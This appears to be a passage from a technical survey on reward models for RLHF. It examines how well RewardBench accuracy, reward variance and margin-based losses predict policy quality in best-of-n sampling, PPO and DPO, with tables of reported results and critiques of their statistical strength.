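Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models in best-of-n sampling. A Tulu 3 model with 8 billion parameters wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks, and each reward model picked one. Across the reward models, the average quality of the picks correlated with RewardBench 2 scores at 0.87. The team used a fairly weak model to write the responses because stronger ones got so many of the 16 right that it hardly mattered which one was picked.

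The 113 models cover a wide range of scores, so a high correlation is weak evidence about small differences. The paper lists individual results for 17 models. A straight line fitted to the 14 that scored at least 49.8 on RewardBench 2 rises by 0.24 points of best-of-16 performance per point of accuracy. A two-point gain in accuracy would therefore be worth about half a point of best-of-16 performance, but individual models typically lie nearly 2 points from the line.

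The team also used these 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO. It averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before training. (The best-of-16 column uses a different set of benchmarks, so the last two columns are not comparable with each other.)

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base model, familiar prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
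| Same, but low accuracy | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as base model | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Tulu base model, Skywork pairs only | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

Within the first group, reward models that differed by 19 points in accuracy produced policies that differed by only 1.2 points, and the more accurate reward models did not always produce the better policies. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6. Each PPO figure comes from the best checkpoint across several settings, so differences this small are probably noise.

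The three Llama-based reward models were the most accurate and scored highest in best-of-16 sampling, yet one of them raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points. Lowering the KL weight did not close the gap. Tulu 3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct start from the same pretrained network, so a difference in later training was enough to cause the problem. Reward models trained only on the Skywork pairs, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO, also did worse than the first group.

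Malik and colleagues do not establish why it matters that the reward model and the policy share a base model, and they tested only one policy. But the result complicates the case for ensembles of different base models, since most members would have a different base model from the policy. Nobody in these experiments trained a policy with such an ensemble, so it is unclear whether averaging the members' scores would correct for the mismatch or carry it into the combined score.

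### Plain, margin and scaled losses in direct preference optimization

HelpSteer2-Preference also compares the three losses in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the pairs. DPO scores a response with the expression from the KL penalty, β × log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], so any loss on the score gap also works in DPO. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with each loss, searching the same learning rates and KL weights.

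| Training | MT-Bench (1 to 10) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| DPO, plain loss | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| DPO, margin loss | 8.58 | 41.1 | 52.6 |
| DPO, scaled loss | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 |
| PPO with the best reward model | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 |
| REINFORCE with the same reward model | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 |

The three losses' Arena Hard scores span 0.3 points, each with a 95 percent interval of nearly three points either way. Their AlpacaEval 2 scores span 0.7 points, with standard errors of about 1.7. Wang and colleagues conclude that the scaled loss does best, but its clearest lead is 0.08 points on MT-Bench, a 160-prompt benchmark they also used when choosing checkpoints. There is therefore no clear sign on these benchmarks of the scaled loss's roughly one-point lead on RewardBench. This is only indirect evidence about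 reward models, because DPO doesn't use one.

Changing the reinforcement learning algorithm made far more difference. With the same reward model, a policy trained with REINFORCE scored 26 points higher on Arena Hard than one trained with PPO, a more complex algorithm. The REINFORCE policy reached much higher rewards during training, and its responses were about a fifth longer.

The policy did score higher when the reward model was much more accurate. The team's policy scored 58.6 on Arena Hard after PPO with a reward model that scores 94.1 on RewardBench, but 49.3 with an older reward model that scores 88.8. However, the two reward models also differ in base model and data, and the policy trained with the better one had a second round of PPO, which did not help the policy trained with the older one.

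### Why the spread of scores matters

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses their size. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model can rank every response correctly and still train a policy very slowly. This happens when the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores across the policy's own responses to a prompt, is low. If those responses all get nearly the same score, training does little to favor one over another.

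In a hypothetical example, two reward models both give scores from 0 to 1. The policy generates responses A, B and C equally often and almost never generates D.

| Response | True quality | First model's score | Second model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

The first model orders all six pairs correctly. The second reverses B and C, so its accuracy is 83 percent. But nearly all of the first model's range lies between D and the other three, and its reward variance is 0.0003, compared with 0.062 for the second.

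Suppose the policy has one adjustable number, a logit, for each response. The gradient for each logit is the response's probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average score. For A, this gradient is 0.007 under the first model and 0.111 under the second. Ignoring any KL penalty, average true quality initially rises ten times as fast with the less accurate model.

Razin and colleagues prove that, for language models in general, the training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. They also prove, for a simplified policy with one logit per response, that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost entirely inaccurate one. This second result shows that such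 reward models exist, but not that accurate ones tend to make training slow.

In their main experiment, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy and treated ArmoRM's scores as the truth. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback. A sixth ranked responses exactly as ArmoRM did but scored them closer together. They put all scores on a common scale before comparing variances.

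| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Trained half on each | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Trained on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

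The compressed model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the trained models raised it more than ArmoRM itself did. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The second correlation is negative partly because the experiment included a model built to be accurate but to raise the reward slowly. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

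Reward variance also depends on the policy. When the team trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models, the best reward model differed across policies. This fits the RewardBench 2 results, although Malik and colleagues did not test whether low variance explains their mismatched cases.

### What this means for margins

A margin widens score gaps, so it might easily raise the variance. Razin and colleagues suggest this but did not try it. Multiplying all scores by a constant is not enough, because it enlarges the noise in the gradient along with the signal. It did not change the results in their preliminary experiments, and it has the same effect as lowering the KL weight, which a developer can do directly.

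When scores are divided by their overall standard deviation, a margin increases the gaps between the policy's own responses only if it widens them by a larger factor than the overall spread. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 and two typical responses from the policy differ by 0.5, so the normalised gap is 0.25. If a margin doubles every gap, the normalised gap stays at 0.25. If it doubles mainly the wide gaps, the standard deviation may reach 4 while the typical gap grows only to 0.6, and the normalised gap falls to 0.15.

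Margins based on preference strength could easily have this second effect, since Llama 2's margins pushed the scores towards two extremes. A good policy's responses to one prompt are often close in quality, and these margins are small or zero for such pairs. Margins that target hard pairs would be better suited to telling these responses apart, but they also widen the score gaps of mislabelled pairs.

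Razin and colleagues point out that using several reward models lowers the risk of relying on one with very low variance. But averaging their scores can also lower variance. When the scores are on a common scale, the variance of their average can never exceed the average of the individual models' variances, and it is lower where the models disagree.

### The accuracy paradox and later results

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models, in the middle of the range they tested. They trained T5 policies of three sizes with PPO to answer factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness, and the team varied each model's accuracy by stopping its training at different points. The relevance model's accuracy ranged from 49 to 69 percent.

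The paper attributes this to overfitting in the most accurate reward models, but its design leaves other explanations open. Longer training can change the scale of the scores as well as their accuracy, which alters the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. The judges were three other reward models, whose accuracies of 70 to 78 percent were barely higher than those of the best models tested. Reward variance may explain some of the results, since the most effective reward models gave more variable rewards for relevance and completeness, though less variable ones for factuality. Chen and colleagues list the single dataset, the T5 policies and the single reward-model architecture as limitations.

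Later work supports the weaker claim that accuracy on a general benchmark is a poor guide to the resulting policy. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The largest reward model gave the best Arena Hard results, but a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to a better policy. When trained with the smallest reward model, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer responses, while response lengths were much more stable with the largest.

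Even success in best-of-n sampling doesn't guarantee success in reinforcement learning. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), a plain Bradley-Terry model and two alternatives performed about equally well in best-of-n when scored by a gold reward model, but the policies trained with the two alternatives quickly got worse during PPO. A reward model can also improve training in a way that accuracy on a fixed test set would not measure. For example, the ensembles tested by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues delayed over-optimisation.

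In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose testing a reward model differently, by freezing it and training a small classifier on its internal states to recognise qualities such as harmlessness, correctness and verbosity. They report that the classifier's accuracy correlates strongly with the quality of policies after PPO.

### Comparing the strength of two preferences

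Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, observed a trade-off between accuracy and generation within a single study of margins. Their annotation asks which of two preference pairs shows the stronger preference. The score gap of the weaker pair then serves as the margin for the stronger one:

loss = −log σ(gap of stronger pair − gap of weaker pair).

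Training treats the weaker pair's gap as a constant, because the model could otherwise lower the loss by reversing that pair's ranking. The team applied this method to DPO and chose the comparisons in two ways. The iterative version compares every pair with two weaker ones, so all pairs are trained equally often. The random version matches pairs at random, so pairs with strong preferences are trained more often.

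The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback, averaged over six seeds. The margins in the third row and the weights in the fourth come from UltraFeedback's ratings. A gold reward model, UltraRM, judged the comparisons against plain DPO.

| Method | Accuracy on UltraFeedback (%) | Wins against plain DPO (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2 | not applicable | 11.7 |
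| Constant margin of 1 | 71.2 | 54.9 | 11.7 |
| Margin from ratings | 71.9 | 61.3 | 12.4 |
| Scaled loss | 72.1 | 53.7 | 11.0 |
| Stronger-pair margin, iterative | 80.0 | 57.8 | 12.3 |
| Stronger-pair margin, random | 71.1 | 62.4 | 14.2 |

The iterative version is nearly 9 points more accurate than the random version but writes worse responses. It classifies more weak preferences correctly but fewer strong ones. Much of its accuracy may not come from the new annotations, because replacing them with random labels slightly raised test-set accuracy while lowering the win rate. The random version scored 2.1 points higher on RewardBench, which differs from the training data.

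In a second experiment, GPT-4.1 compared the pairs, and each method was trained on 5,000 preferences. The scaled loss raised accuracy by 1.2 points over plain DPO but won only 50.7 percent of comparisons against it. Using margins from ratings lowered accuracy by 1.5 points but won 56.9 percent of comparisons. Using random margins barely changed accuracy and won 62.2 percent.

These results are the best evidence in this group that margins can improve responses without improving accuracy. But in DPO the same network is both scorer and policy, so the results may not carry over to a separate reward model. A margin in DPO also requires larger changes in the policy's probabilities, so some of the gain may come from moving further from the initial policy. Even the constant margin won 54.9 percent of comparisons with no change in accuracy.

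### Accuracy as a minimum requirement

Malik and colleagues call benchmark accuracy a "prerequisite" for good reinforcement learning, though not a sufficient one. They tested low-accuracy reward models, including some deliberately trained on reversed preferences. Training with one that scored 42.0 on RewardBench 2 still raised the policy's average from 54.1 to 56.4, but one that scored 21.9 left it almost unchanged, and one that scored 6.1 lowered it to 38.0. With matching base models and prompts, the benefit of higher accuracy levelled off at a score of about 50, well below what the best current reward models score.

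Razin and colleagues also argue that accuracy matters. Their argument about slow training applies to the early stages, and inaccurate reward models are more likely to make the true reward fall later. Among the public reward models they tested, the one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for every policy. It produced the largest rise in its own reward, but not in the true reward. Policies trained with more accurate reward models typically reached a given true reward at a smaller KL distance from the initial policy. In best-of-n sampling, a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always optimal, however small the differences between its rewards.

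How well accuracy predicts the policy's improvement depends on the test data. The reward model that Razin and colleagues trained only on UltraFeedback responses was 76 percent accurate on such responses but 59 percent accurate on the policy's own, and it trained the policy poorly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) likewise found that accuracy on prompts from the policy's training set predicted improvement much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2, which correlated negatively with improvement. A developer can measure accuracy on the policy's own responses by sampling several for each of its training prompts and having people or a trusted judge rank them. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own base model and prompts instead of using the released model.
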